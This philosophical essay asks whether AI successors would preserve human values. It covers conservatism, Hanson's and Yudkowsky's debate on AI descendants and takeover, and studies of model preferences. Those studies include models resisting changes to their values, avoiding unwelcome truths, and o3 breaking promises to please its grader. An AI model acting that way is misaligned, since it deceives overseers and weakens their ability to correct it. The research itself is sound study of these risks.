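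On Bader's reading, Cohen's bias also covers future things, as long as they will exist whatever we choose. If the island language is certain to give way to another, the bias gives extra weight to both languages, so it gives nobody a reason to regret the change. The last speakers of the island language would surely grieve anyway, which their personal attachment to it could explain. But anyone who accepts Sutton's claim that AI will inevitably succeed humans would lose one of Cohen's reasons for mourning them.

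Pugh and his co-authors suspect that much of the intuition comes from shared history. Suppose Michelangelo finishes Eve without harming David, then immediately thinks of an even better statue that he can make only by destroying Eve. Destroying Eve seems far less objectionable than destroying David, although both statues exist. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, argues that we have reason to preserve things because people are attached to them and breaking those attachments is painful. This explains why a language invented last week has a weaker claim to preservation than the island's. But if pain were the whole reason, grandchildren who grew up happily with the richer language would have lost nothing. Cohen thinks something valuable would be gone even if nobody missed it.

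### Scheffler on tradition and later generations

Samuel Scheffler, a philosopher at New York University, distinguishes valuing something from believing that it is valuable. Most people believe that many languages are valuable, but those who value a particular language are upset when it declines and think they have reasons to look after it. In his essay "The Normativity of Tradition", Scheffler considers why people follow their traditions. One reason is that a tradition lets them preserve what they value for longer than any one person could.

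Kumar (2018), in *Scheffler, Tradition and Value*, replies that people's reasons for following traditions do not by themselves show that it is rational to value tradition for its own sake. The objection is fair, because a family that kept up a blood feud for two centuries could have the same motives as one that taught its children old laments.

In his best-known argument, Scheffler asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth 30 days after they die. He also discusses *The Children of Men*, a novel by P. D. James in which people can no longer have babies. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, the characters lose interest even in food, sex and nature. Scheffler conjectures that real people in that situation would also stop valuing many of their activities, even though nobody would die early. He concludes that people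 are less selfish than they think, because finding their own lives worthwhile depends on strangers living after them.

If all the speakers of an island's language were over 60 and no child was learning it, an islander halfway through a 40-year project to write its dictionary would have an obvious reason to stop. Even with a million speakers left, the work would already have lost much of its point.

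The evidence for this conjecture is a novel and readers' guesses about how they would feel. If all meaning came from later generations, the last generation would have none, and so neither would any generation before it. Scheffler avoids this problem by claiming only that many activities depend on later generations for their meaning, so the last two islanders could still enjoy others, such as trading insults.

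Machine speakers raise the question of who counts as a later generation. An essay on the website of IEET, a technology ethics institute, interprets Scheffler as requiring later people to share at least some of our values, aspirations and needs, though not to live exactly as we do. Machines that cared about the island's poems might meet that condition. But *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?* (2021) stresses that Scheffler is concerned with future generations, not with future persons or sentient beings as such. If the machines had learned the language from recordings, it would be unclear whether they were a later generation of islanders or just an audience for them. If they valued nothing, they would continue the tradition only by reproducing it mechanically.

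### Burke and Hayek on useful knowledge

The best-known argument for keeping old institutions is instrumental. In 1790 the politician Edmund Burke attacked the French revolutionaries for trying to redesign society from first principles. He thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people did better to draw on what nations had learned over the ages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many commentators see the combination of this distrust of abstract reasoning and an appeal to living tradition as the core of conservatism.

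The twentieth-century economist Friedrich Hayek explained why a central planner would struggle to replace such institutions. Much useful knowledge is dispersed, as when one shopkeeper knows which customers pay late and one farmer knows which field floods. Much of it is also tacit, meaning people can use it but can't put it into words. Prices, customs and laws let everyone benefit from knowledge that no one person has in full.

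An island language might have 40 words for states of the sea, many of them coined for dangerous conditions after someone drowned. An official who replaced the language could discard these warnings without knowing they existed. Scholars who archived it might still miss what its speakers knew but could not explain.

This argument is weaker if a mind can rebuild the knowledge. A capable AI could measure the currents, study the wrecks and learn everything useful that the 40 words convey, without learning the words. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that human professionals had developed. But Go has fixed rules and a clear way to score the result, while nobody knows how to score a whole way of life. Dispersed knowledge also changes daily, so even a very clever AI would have to keep observing people and asking them questions.

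Cohen's argument does not weaken in the same way. Being able to replace everything useful about the island language is not a reason to give it up, just as being able to carve Eve is not a reason to smash David. If AI could reconstruct any practical knowledge on demand, arguments like Cohen's and Scheffler's might be the only ones left for keeping the language. Burke's reasons were not all practical either, since he also described society as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, which is close to Scheffler's view.

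The table lists what each view would count as lost.

| | Islanders still speak it | Complete archive, no speakers | Richer language replaces it | Only machines speak it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen, valuing the valuable | Nothing | The practice of speaking, though the texts survive | This particular language, even if the gain justifies the switch | Little, unless human speakers were part of what made it that language |
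| Cohen, valuing the valued | Nothing | Its place in people's lives | Its place in the lives of those who grew up with it | Its place in people's lives |
| Scheffler | Nothing, as long as children learn it | The future that gave speakers' work much of its point | The island's tradition, though the islanders still have descendants | Depends on whether the machines value it and count as a later generation |
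| Burke and Hayek | Nothing | Know-how that the scholars failed to record | Know-how that the new language does not carry over | Know-how that people can no longer use directly |
| Only total value counts | The gain from switching, if there is one | Whatever good its speakers would have got from it, beyond what they get from another language | Nothing, if the total rises | Nothing, if the machines' use of it creates at least as much value |

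### Is this just a bias toward the status quo?

People often prefer whatever they already have. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar, then offered to swap them. About 90% kept what they had, although random assignment should have left about half preferring the other gift. In another study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3% chose to keep their own service and 5.8% chose the most reliable one.

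Bostrom and Ord propose a test for this bias. They ask people who think that increasing some quantity would be bad whether decreasing it would be good. Anyone who rejects both changes must explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to human intelligence. Many people oppose raising it but would be horrified by a plan to lower it, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the ideal level.

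There can be good reasons to keep the status quo, such as the burden of changing. The United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. To allow for such burdens, Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. In their example, a poison in the water will slightly damage everyone's brain, and people use a permanent gene therapy to cancel the effect. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone is about to become cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord argue that if people would welcome the higher intelligence then, there is a strong case for using the therapy even where nobody was ever poisoned.

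These tests are effective against an islander who wants no new words, because that islander would not want fewer words either and probably can't show that the present vocabulary is exactly the right size. They are much less effective against an islander who refuses to switch languages. Bostrom and Ord designed the tests for quantities that can go up or down, and for judgments about consequences. Someone who objects to replacement is not claiming that the language has an ideal amount of anything.

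Nebel accepts that Cohen's principle produces a bias toward the status quo, but argues that the bias can be rational. The islanders would lose something valuable they already have if they switched to either a richer or a poorer language, which could explain why they reject both. If they had grown up with the richer language, they would have equally good reason to keep it. Nebel sees no contradiction in this, because reasons for loyalty depend on what already exists. But he considers this only a partial defense of the bias, since the benefits of a change can still outweigh the reason to avoid it.

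His defence does not show that any particular preference is free of irrational bias. The students became fond of their mugs within minutes, and electricity reliability is hardly something to cherish for its own sake. We can ask whether the islanders would also regret the loss of a comparable language on the next island. If not, they may be personally attached to their own language, but they probably do not value languages in the impersonal way Cohen had in mind.

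### Traditions with injustice in them

Suppose the island language has one set of pronouns for landowners and another for labourers, and that its greatest epic celebrates a massacre. Cohen's principle gives people no reason to preserve the injustice, because it covers only things that have value. Pugh and his co-authors report that Cohen thought justice should always take priority when it conflicts with the conservative bias.

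The islanders could also reform the language without replacing it. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Swedes largely stopped using titles and formal forms of address, and the language is still recognizably Swedish. The islanders could give up their pronouns in the same way and read the epic without celebrating the killers.

It may be difficult to remove the bad parts of a culture and keep the good ones. Cohen did not want genetic engineers to remove every human flaw, such as envy, partly because he saw flaws as part of the whole that people cherish. A playwright might defend the pronouns on similar grounds if the best scene in the island's drama is the one where a labourer dares to use the landowner's word. But Cohen ranked justice above conservation, which implies that labourers should not have to keep using the pronouns, even if the playwright keeps the scene.

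That ranking creates a problem for Cohen because he was a luck egalitarian, who thought it unjust for some people to be worse off than others through bad luck. No child chooses to be born into a small language, and the island's children may have fewer books and job offers than children on the mainland. If justice always takes priority, Cohen might have to replace the language he wants to protect. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, argues that luck egalitarianism conflicts with Cohen's conservatism, and prefers the view that justice requires everyone to have enough. On that view, the islanders could keep their language once their children had enough opportunities. Teaching the children both languages would remove much of the disadvantage on either view.

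Bader asks whether existing bad things should get extra weight in favour of going if existing good things get extra weight in favour of staying. Suppose an unfair law has a value of −10, but counts as −13 because it already exists. Replacing it with a worse law, at −12, would then look like progress, and people could repeat the mistake until they were miserable. Cohen can avoid this by applying his bias only to good things, but Bader points out that Cohen never explains why good and bad things should be treated differently.

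### If only total value counts

Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* that some of our strongest reasons to care about humanity's future come from our existing attachments rather than a duty to promote the good. Greaves's review of the book, also titled *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, defends the impartial view that everyone's welfare matters equally, whenever they live. She writes that, on a fairly conservative estimate, there could be 10^16 future people. If a richer language made each of their lives just 0.00001% better, it would add as much welfare as a billion entire lives, a thousand times the number of islanders.

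An impartial planner might still protect the island language, because losing it would cause grief and isolation. But on this view the language is not worth preserving for its own sake, and the protection should end once the benefits of replacing the language are large enough. Cohen's defenders can agree that a huge benefit would justify the switch and still hold that the islanders would have lost something the benefit does not replace.

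Scheffler gives four kinds of reason to care about later generations. People love humanity, they value things that would disappear with it, their own projects depend on later people, and this dependence creates something like a relationship of mutual exchange. Greaves objects that the reasons based on love and valuing mostly describe that people do care, without explaining why they should. If the reasons based on projects are selfish, she finds it "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions is at stake. Scheffler denies that they are selfish, because people have an interest in later generations partly because those generations already matter to them. Greaves thinks this brings his account back to the usual one, in which we care about future people because they matter.

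She is right that an attachment does not justify itself, as the blood feud shows. But her own account also has to start from an assumption, that welfare matters, and it does not explain why a mother should sing her child this lullaby instead of a slightly better one. An impartial theorist can answer that such attachments usually make people happier. That answer works in most families, so the theorist and Cohen really disagree only about attachments that no longer do anyone any good.

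Scheffler also rejects the impartial view's neutrality about time. *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025) gives his example of a person who will write six good books in all. The writer might reasonably care how many are already written and how many are still to come, even though the total is the same. This makes it less obvious that caring about one's place in time is always a mistake, but it does not show that people may give later generations less weight.

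Pugh and his co-authors think Cohen's conservatism seems to favour extending existing lives over creating new people. Scheffler draws the opposite conclusion from his own form of conservatism, because many of the things people value will survive only if someone takes them over. The island language supports his view. Even if doctors could keep all million speakers alive for centuries, the language would have no more children's rhymes or playground slang unless the islanders also had children.

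## Would AI that learns from human culture carry on human values?

If many valued things will survive only when someone carries them on, AI systems might do this. Hanson thinks they have already started, and argues that people should regard future AIs as their descendants. Yudkowsky thinks an AI could read everything humans have written and still build a future with almost nothing of value in it.

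### Hanson's case for AI descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of that person and their descendants. These were mostly DNA for billions of years, but he says that in humans they have been mostly culture for at least the last ten thousand. For example, a girl who learns to haggle in a market gets that behaviour from the people around her, whatever her DNA.

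AI developers are now passing on many of these cultural genes. They want AIs that can share the human world, so they train them to express and value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. When those AIs help to build newer ones, they will tend to pass on the same features. Hanson concludes that future AIs are "literally our descendants". In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he explains that Darwin's theory, in its general form, applies to anything, including DNA, that tends to cause later things that resemble it and share this tendency.

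Hanson says that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He counts future advanced AIs as descendants, not rivals, because they do not exist yet. He compares people who fear them to someone who wants to keep everyone on Earth because people in space might one day outnumber and attack those who stayed. Before anyone has left, the future space people are just some of Earth's descendants, and Hanson sees no general evolutionary reason to be hostile to them.

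He defines "descendant" very broadly. He accepts that you leave descendants when you kick a pebble into other pebbles, or write a novel that inspires similar ones. He therefore ranks descendants by how much they are worth indulging, and puts highest those that inherit many of your features, need your support, do little harm to your other descendants and are likely to spread widely. He expects advanced AIs to do well on all four criteria.

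### Why care about such descendants?

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on the blog On Memetics, objects that Hanson mixes up separate lines of inheritance. AIs will probably inherit people's ideas, but they will not inherit their DNA unless someone makes a great effort to preserve it. On this view, people's resistance to being replaced is ordinary competition between lineages, not an evolutionary mistake. The post adds that Hanson's definition would count the bacteria that leave a person's gut as that person's descendants.

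Hanson's ranking accounts for the bacteria, which share few of a person's features. But he never explains why people should side with their culture when it threatens their children, so the ranking doesn't resolve the conflict between lineages.

Several readers of Hanson's post objected more simply that even if AIs are descendants in his technical sense, that gives nobody a reason to care about them. People love particular children, or humanity in general, and seldom care about descendants as a category. This objection seems right. Calling both AIs and grandchildren "descendants" doesn't give them the same claim on anyone. Hanson writes that natural selection "does not approve" of favouring your own generation, but what natural selection favours doesn't determine what people ought to want. A couple who use contraception and adopt a child are not making a mistake, even if they leave few copies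 of their DNA.

Hanson's own qualifications also weaken his argument. He allows that hostility to space settlement might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to do badly in space. Anyone who expects their grandchildren to do badly in a world full of powerful AIs is in the same position. They can sensibly object before those AIs exist, just as a farmer can object to a new species of rabbit before any arrive. AIs that wiped out humanity would also fail Hanson's condition about doing little harm to other descendants.

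Adoption supports part of Hanson's case, because it shows that people can regard someone as fully their own without shared DNA. A violin teacher may feel much the same about a pupil who carries on her way of playing. These ties come from a shared life or shared work. Hanson's argument is therefore strongest for people who value what the AIs would inherit, and it works only if the AIs do inherit it.

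### How much can a future lose?

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* that an inheritance of human values can be nearly complete and still be worthless. Besides the mind that never gets bored, he describes one that wants the feelings humans enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels as if it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Such a mind could know a great deal about human culture, and understand friendship well enough to imitate the feeling perfectly, without having any friends.

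He expects some readers to say they would happily leave the future to minds nothing like their own. He suspects they are picturing strange civilizations full of curiosity and delight. But curiosity and delight are human values too, and only some humans wish for a varied universe. If future minds lack that wish, they won't work to make the universe varied.

Yudkowsky argues that most possible minds would not get bored as humans do. They would explore to find out what works only while exploring was useful, then repeat the best option they had found. Humans go on wanting novelty for its own sake, which he considers an accident of evolution. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a page of readers' comments on his post, one commenter roughly estimates that an evolved alien species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, might have something like human boredom, and would be unlikely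 to have a sense of humour. The commenter thinks a paperclip maximizer would be less likely to have anything like pleasure and pain or boredom. Language models belong to neither group, because they learn from human writing.

How much value would survive if AI successors took over depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose value has ten equally important parts and the successors lack one. Then 90% of the value survives if the parts add, but none survives if they multiply. If the successors instead have all ten parts, each at 90% of full strength, 90% survives if the parts add, but only about 35% if they multiply.

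Yudkowsky says that losing some single values would destroy all the worth of the future and losing others would not, so neither rule fits his view exactly. His examples seem to support this distinction. Endless repetition does spoil everything else, but a civilization full of friendship and discovery would surely be worth something even if nobody in it had a sense of humor.

Powerful optimization could make a small difference between an AI's goals and human goals much more harmful. Carlsmith traces this idea to "extremal Goodhart", a version of the rule that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. For example, sweeter desserts are often better among ordinary desserts, but a cook who searched every possible dessert for the sweetest would serve a bowl of sugar. Likewise, an AI whose goals are slightly wrong might choose well among familiar options but terribly among all possible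 ones. Carlsmith points out that this is not a proof. Nobody has worked out in general how wrong a goal must be, or how wide the search, before pursuing that goal leads to bad results.

Hanson read all the posts behind Yudkowsky's conclusion and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had also been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate because people judge it by the values it gave them. His answer is consistent, but an AI successor could say the same about the path that led to its own values.

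### Does training fix what a mind wants?

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a mind does not determine what it will want later. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food. Those ancestors' descendants invented sucralose, which is very sweet but supplies almost no energy. Selection also favoured sex because it led to children, and people invented contraception. Similarly, an AI trained to be obedient might obey while it is weak, then invent what the book calls "its own sucralose version of subservience" once it has enough power.

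Training acts on behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. An AI whose goal is to help people and one whose goal is to get them to press a "thumbs up" button may give identical answers for years. They would act differently only when the second one found an easier way to get the button pressed.

In *If AIs are trained on human data*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human writing makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts, but say it does not help much. By comparison, they say, a million monkeys with typewriters are astronomically more likely to produce the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, than all of Shakespeare, but there is no real hope of either.

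This comparison assumes much of what they need to show. Monkeys type at random, while training pushes a model closer to human text at every step. Carlsmith's review of their argument, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, identifies a more relevant difference. Natural selection could not make people want to spread their genes as such, because nobody had the concept of a gene until recently. A language model has a concept of honesty before its developers start rewarding honest answers, so the reward can link the model's motivation to that concept. Carlsmith agrees that a model can understand honesty and not care about it, but he thinks understanding it early makes caring more likely.

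Readers also disputed whether the sucralose example was as unpredictable as the book suggests. Falk Lieder argued that sweetness is a rough signal of useful food, so someone who knew this could have guessed that people would eventually find a substance that tasted sweet without being useful food. Erich Grunewald replied that this reasoning would not have predicted poetry, chess or monasteries. Both seem right, since we can expect a trained mind to end up with some unintended wants without being able to list them beforehand.

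Another reader quoted Maarten Boudry's comparison with dogs. Most dogs are friendly because breeders choose friendly animals and put down those that attack people. AI developers also choose which systems to build on, so breeding is a better comparison for their work than evolution in the wild. But it is least helpful in the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, where nobody could overpower the AI the way a breeder can always overpower a dog that turns out badly.

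Carlsmith suspects that they are partly right about today's methods, and that AIs' motives may be quite alien. He is less pessimistic because an AI can be useful without perfect goals if it follows instructions and refuses to seize power, and it might do both for peculiar reasons. Image-recognition programs, for example, misread some pictures that would fool no human, yet they work well enough in ordinary use. But he says it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to refuse power.

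His argument is about safety, and a safe AI does not have to carry on human values. If it follows instructions, the people who instruct it can carry on their values themselves. A successor would have nobody to instruct it, so it would need good values of its own.

### Would human descendants do any better?

Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replies that the book's argument proves too much. Selection and training will also change future humans, since schools, families and media train people. If nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, nobody can predict what our great-grandchildren will want, and they will be far more powerful than we are. By the same reasoning, they would be joyless and would kill anyone weaker. Almost nobody believes this, so Hanson concludes that something is wrong with the reasoning.

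He also doubts three of the book's claims: that joy is rare among possible minds, that training allows no predictions at all, and that people must exert all their influence at the start. He thinks people may instead have a long period in which to see how AIs behave and reward what they like.

Human values do change. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, Hanson says people eagerly change their values about work, family and death. In his view, one faction usually wins a fight, then tells everyone why they should be glad about the result. He asks how far we can trust those stories.

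One answer to Hanson is that human biology limits how much culture can change people. Babies everywhere are born with much the same capacity for pain, attachment and boredom, and each generation's culture builds on those capacities. An Athenian slave owner and a modern abolitionist disagree profoundly about slavery, but both love their children and get tired of hearing the same story. An AI could lack any of these feelings. Hanson replies that culture makes humans very pliable too, and he suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares think culture matters little compared with DNA.

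The biological answer is fairly strong for the next few generations. Culture explains most of the growth in human power over the last 20,000 years, but that does not show that culture can remove any human feeling. The biological limit would weaken if people began to redesign their brains or left biology behind, as Hanson thinks they may, and his comparison would then be much more persuasive.

Nobody has shown that shared biology is enough to produce shared values, either. Carlsmith mentions classical and negative utilitarians, philosophers who have similar bodies and thinking styles and even write for the same blogs. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would give to charity in everyday life, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss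 and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith tests Hanson's reply by asking what the ancient Greeks would think of us. People today are glad that the Greeks did not fix everyone's values in place, but this proves little, because beings who loved suffering would also be glad that their future came about. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us after careful thought. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he came to agree, then the later rejection of slavery was good by his own standards.

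Hanson cannot easily use that answer, because he denies that careful thought caused most of the change. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us, even after reflection, and that we should have no more control over the future than they did. Together, these views imply that we should accept a future that would horrify us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the Greeks would be.

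Hanson has found a real inconsistency in people who fear that AIs will have different values but give no thought to how human values may change. They could resolve it by worrying about both. Hanson also objects that aligning AIs would amount to enslaving them or controlling their minds. Carlsmith answers with a thought experiment in which a boulder is rolling toward a button that will create Sally, who cares only about paperclips. He argues that someone who diverts the boulder to another button that creates Bill instead has not brainwashed Sally. Still, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about deciding what future minds will value.

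He is less impressed by Hanson's reasons for expecting AIs to resemble us. Developers will train AIs to fit into human jobs, but an AI could do a nurse's job well without caring about patients. The laws that protect humans may also stop working if AIs hold most of the physical power.

### Which human values do models learn?

A language model learns to continue text by and about all sorts of people, so it has to be able to portray a kind nurse, a swindler and a tyrant. Developers then train it to behave as one character, a helpful assistant. Carlsmith finds that when models misbehave, their aims are mostly recognizable. They try to finish a task, to be helpful, or to avoid harm, or they slip into another familiar personality. By November 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, although some models' written reasoning gave him the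 impression of a strange mind.

Hanson claims that AIs inherit human culture, but that culture includes tyrants. An AI that learned to rule from the lives of emperors would be carrying on a human tradition, but few people would want it as humanity's heir.

Some human cultures are also better represented than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Tao and colleagues compared five of OpenAI's GPT models with national surveys of people's values. All five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Models learn mostly from English text on the internet, so they may carry on other cultures' values rather than those of people who have written little online, such as the speakers of a small island language.

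Different models also stated almost identical values in a comparison described in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), and their values were far more alike than those of different humans. A future run by many AIs could therefore be less varied than their number suggests.

### Stated preferences and real choices

A model that can describe human values may or may not act on them. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, began with what models say they prefer. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions in different orders and fitted the answers to this formula:

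P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here μ is the average value the model assigns to an outcome, σ² is the variance of that value between answers, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the result into a probability. If the average value is 2 for x and 1 for y, and both variances are 1, the predicted probability that the model chooses x is about 76%. A good fit means that a single ranking explains the choices well.

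The fit improved as models became more capable. A model's preferences are inconsistent if they form a cycle, such as preferring a parrot to a kayak, the kayak to a holiday and the holiday to the parrot. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. Larger models also had preferences more similar to each other's, which Mazeika and colleagues think is probably because they learned from overlapping text.

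Some of the rankings were troubling. The researchers varied the number of lives in each outcome and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models mostly disliked gaining power by force. But they also ranked having their values changed lower than smaller models did, so mistakes in their values might be harder to correct if they acted on that preference.

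In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They first measured seven models' preferences about religions, animal species, countries and policies, and could predict 94.4% of choices they had not used for the measurement. They then told each model that it was in a competition to write an essay, a grant summary, an accident report or a translation, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if it won. Three other models judged pairs of entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

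| First version of the prompt | Second version | Share of judged wins for the first, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Plea for its best effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance, and the plea for effort shows that the models had room to improve. A preference for Japanese lives over American ones may therefore be little more than a pattern in how models answer odd questions. The harmful outcomes did lower the quality of the work, and Zhou and Ackerman had picked ones that developers had probably trained models to avoid. In this experiment, deliberately taught values appeared to affect behaviour, while unintended preferences did not. However, a test of writing quality cannot show what a model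 would do with real control over people's lives.

Wang and colleagues found preferences in the choices of 20 models, which picked between two tasks and then had to start the one they picked. One choice was between a shorter and a longer version of the same job. The models avoided the longer version more often when the job was tedious, like sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors. More capable models showed this difference more strongly, even though developers often reward models for finishing tedious work.

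This avoidance of a long list of Roman numerals looks a little like boredom, the value Yudkowsky feared an AI might lack. It may be something much simpler, since a model could avoid such a list without wanting novelty for its own sake. But human writing contains many complaints about dull work and very little praise for it, so a model could well pick up this trait from its training text. At the least, the behavior is a hint that training can leave a model with human-like tendencies nobody asked for.

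When the models chose which questions to answer, they also showed a less welcome tendency to avoid those whose honest answer would upset the person asking. The researchers estimated that, given a choice between such a question and an otherwise similar one with little risk of upsetting anyone, a model would choose the upsetting one only about one time in seven. Many people avoid awkward truths too, but hardly any would count this among the values they hope to pass on.

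An AI's actions are also a better guide to its later behaviour than its words. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their choices between uncertain outcomes, and found that these matched the models' further actions much better than their stated preferences did. A good test of whether an AI has inherited a value is therefore what it does when acting on that value means giving up something else.

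### Honest as long as honesty is rewarded

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on OpenAI's model o3. Developers train such models with a grader, an automated process that scores their answers. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, therefore had to make the two behave differently.

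Two copies of the same model were each trained on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task but OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the opposite. Each copy then got a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor. If the model cared only about what its developers wanted, it should keep the promise more often when it believed they preferred honesty.

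A version from late in o3's training did the reverse. It broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a version from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. The late model plainly had the concept of a promise, and it sometimes acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning before breaking one.

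This is good evidence that a model can understand a human value very well and act on it only when it expects approval. It is weaker evidence about the AIs that people use, because these versions of o3 had not received safety training and the researchers tested them only on programming tasks. The increase was larger in some tests than in others.

Training a model in one narrow habit can change the rest of its behaviour, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models that had learned to cheat on their tasks also behaved worse on unrelated requests, and their own results are consistent with this. They studied a version of gpt-oss-120b, a smaller OpenAI model, that had already learned to cheat on tests. Its choices shifted by 86 percentage points towards the grader's supposed wishes, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

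Developers can reduce this spread by telling a model during training that the cheating is allowed, so that it does not learn to defy anyone. Some bad effects may still remain. Hanson expects AIs to pass human values on to the AIs they help build, but these experiments suggest that each round of training could change what the next AI inherits, even if the training seems unrelated to values.

Safety training may correct much of this, but Højmark and colleagues explain why it could also hide it. A model that seeks the grader's approval will learn to behave well wherever it expects to be graded, so it will score very well on tests. If AIs replaced humans, no human grader would be left, and a model that had been honest only to gain approval would have no reason to stay honest.

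## Could one AI system outpace the rest of the world?

A model that behaves well only while someone grades it is much more dangerous if nobody can stop it. Suppose an AI recommends the wrong dose of a drug to one hospital. Patients do better at hospitals that use other systems, and eventually somebody notices the difference and corrects the dose. If one AI advised every hospital and hid its errors, nobody could compare its patients' results with those of another system.

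If ability depends on content spread across millions of people and firms, as Hanson thinks, a single AI can hardly gather enough of it to take over, and the rest of the world can correct its mistakes. If Yudkowsky is right about general problem-solving ability, one AI that thinks far better than everything else might decide alone which parts of humanity's heritage survive.

### First movers

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated this question live in 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The motion was that whoever first achieved an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly become more capable by designing better and better AIs, would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson argued against it. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.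 Hanson thought the shift probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

His post *Debating Yudkowsky* lists what he thinks must happen for the motion to be true. Several powerful insights into thinking in general must remain undiscovered, and each must need a new kind of brain, so that people can't simply adopt it. One team must find such an insight and build an AI around it. That AI must then find the next insight faster than all the other teams combined, and keep going until it can learn more in a few weeks than everyone else knows. Fast chips and editable code don't count, because every team has them.

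Besides chimpanzees, Yudkowsky cited the fact that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which suggests a common source of ability. He also cited the many known faults in human reasoning, which a better design might remove. Hanson answered that separate talents may occur together because clever people tend to have children with each other, or because one skill helps with another. On the faults in reasoning, he argued that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and use of resources, and that cheaper computing will improve accuracy without any new idea.

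These replies show that differences between people need not come from differences in architecture. They don't show that better architectures are rare, so Hanson needed a different kind of evidence.

### Many small improvements

He found it in the economics of innovation, where studies attribute most of the value to a large number of small improvements. Big ideas usually need many small ones to make them work. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he gives the example of the best locomotive available in each year since about 1800. Its speed and efficiency rose fairly smoothly, and the biggest jumps were a small part of the total gain. Similarly, the most cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, in mathematics as in other fields.

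Hanson thinks most of the value of tools also comes from the specific ones. Arithmetic is useful throughout a hospital, but he thinks the hospital gets far more value from its thousands of particular drugs, instruments and procedures. He sees intelligence the same way. He suspects that people who disagree are thinking of someone like the mathematician John von Neumann and assuming that he was better in about five deep ways instead of 100,000 shallow ones.

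If Hanson is right, a laboratory usually gains only a small lead from a discovery, and other laboratories soon copy it or find something as good. He points out that countries that took up farming or industry late still gained a great deal. He also argues that the arrival of humans, farming and industry each made the number of people the world could support grow faster, rather than suddenly making it much larger. He takes this as a sign that each change was mainly a better way of spreading innovations.

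The locomotive graph has an obvious gap because it leaves out the invention of the locomotive. That helps Hanson's opponents less than it might seem, because the first locomotives were hardly faster than a horse. The citations are weaker evidence, because a citation counts the same whether a paper depends entirely on an earlier idea or mentions it in passing.

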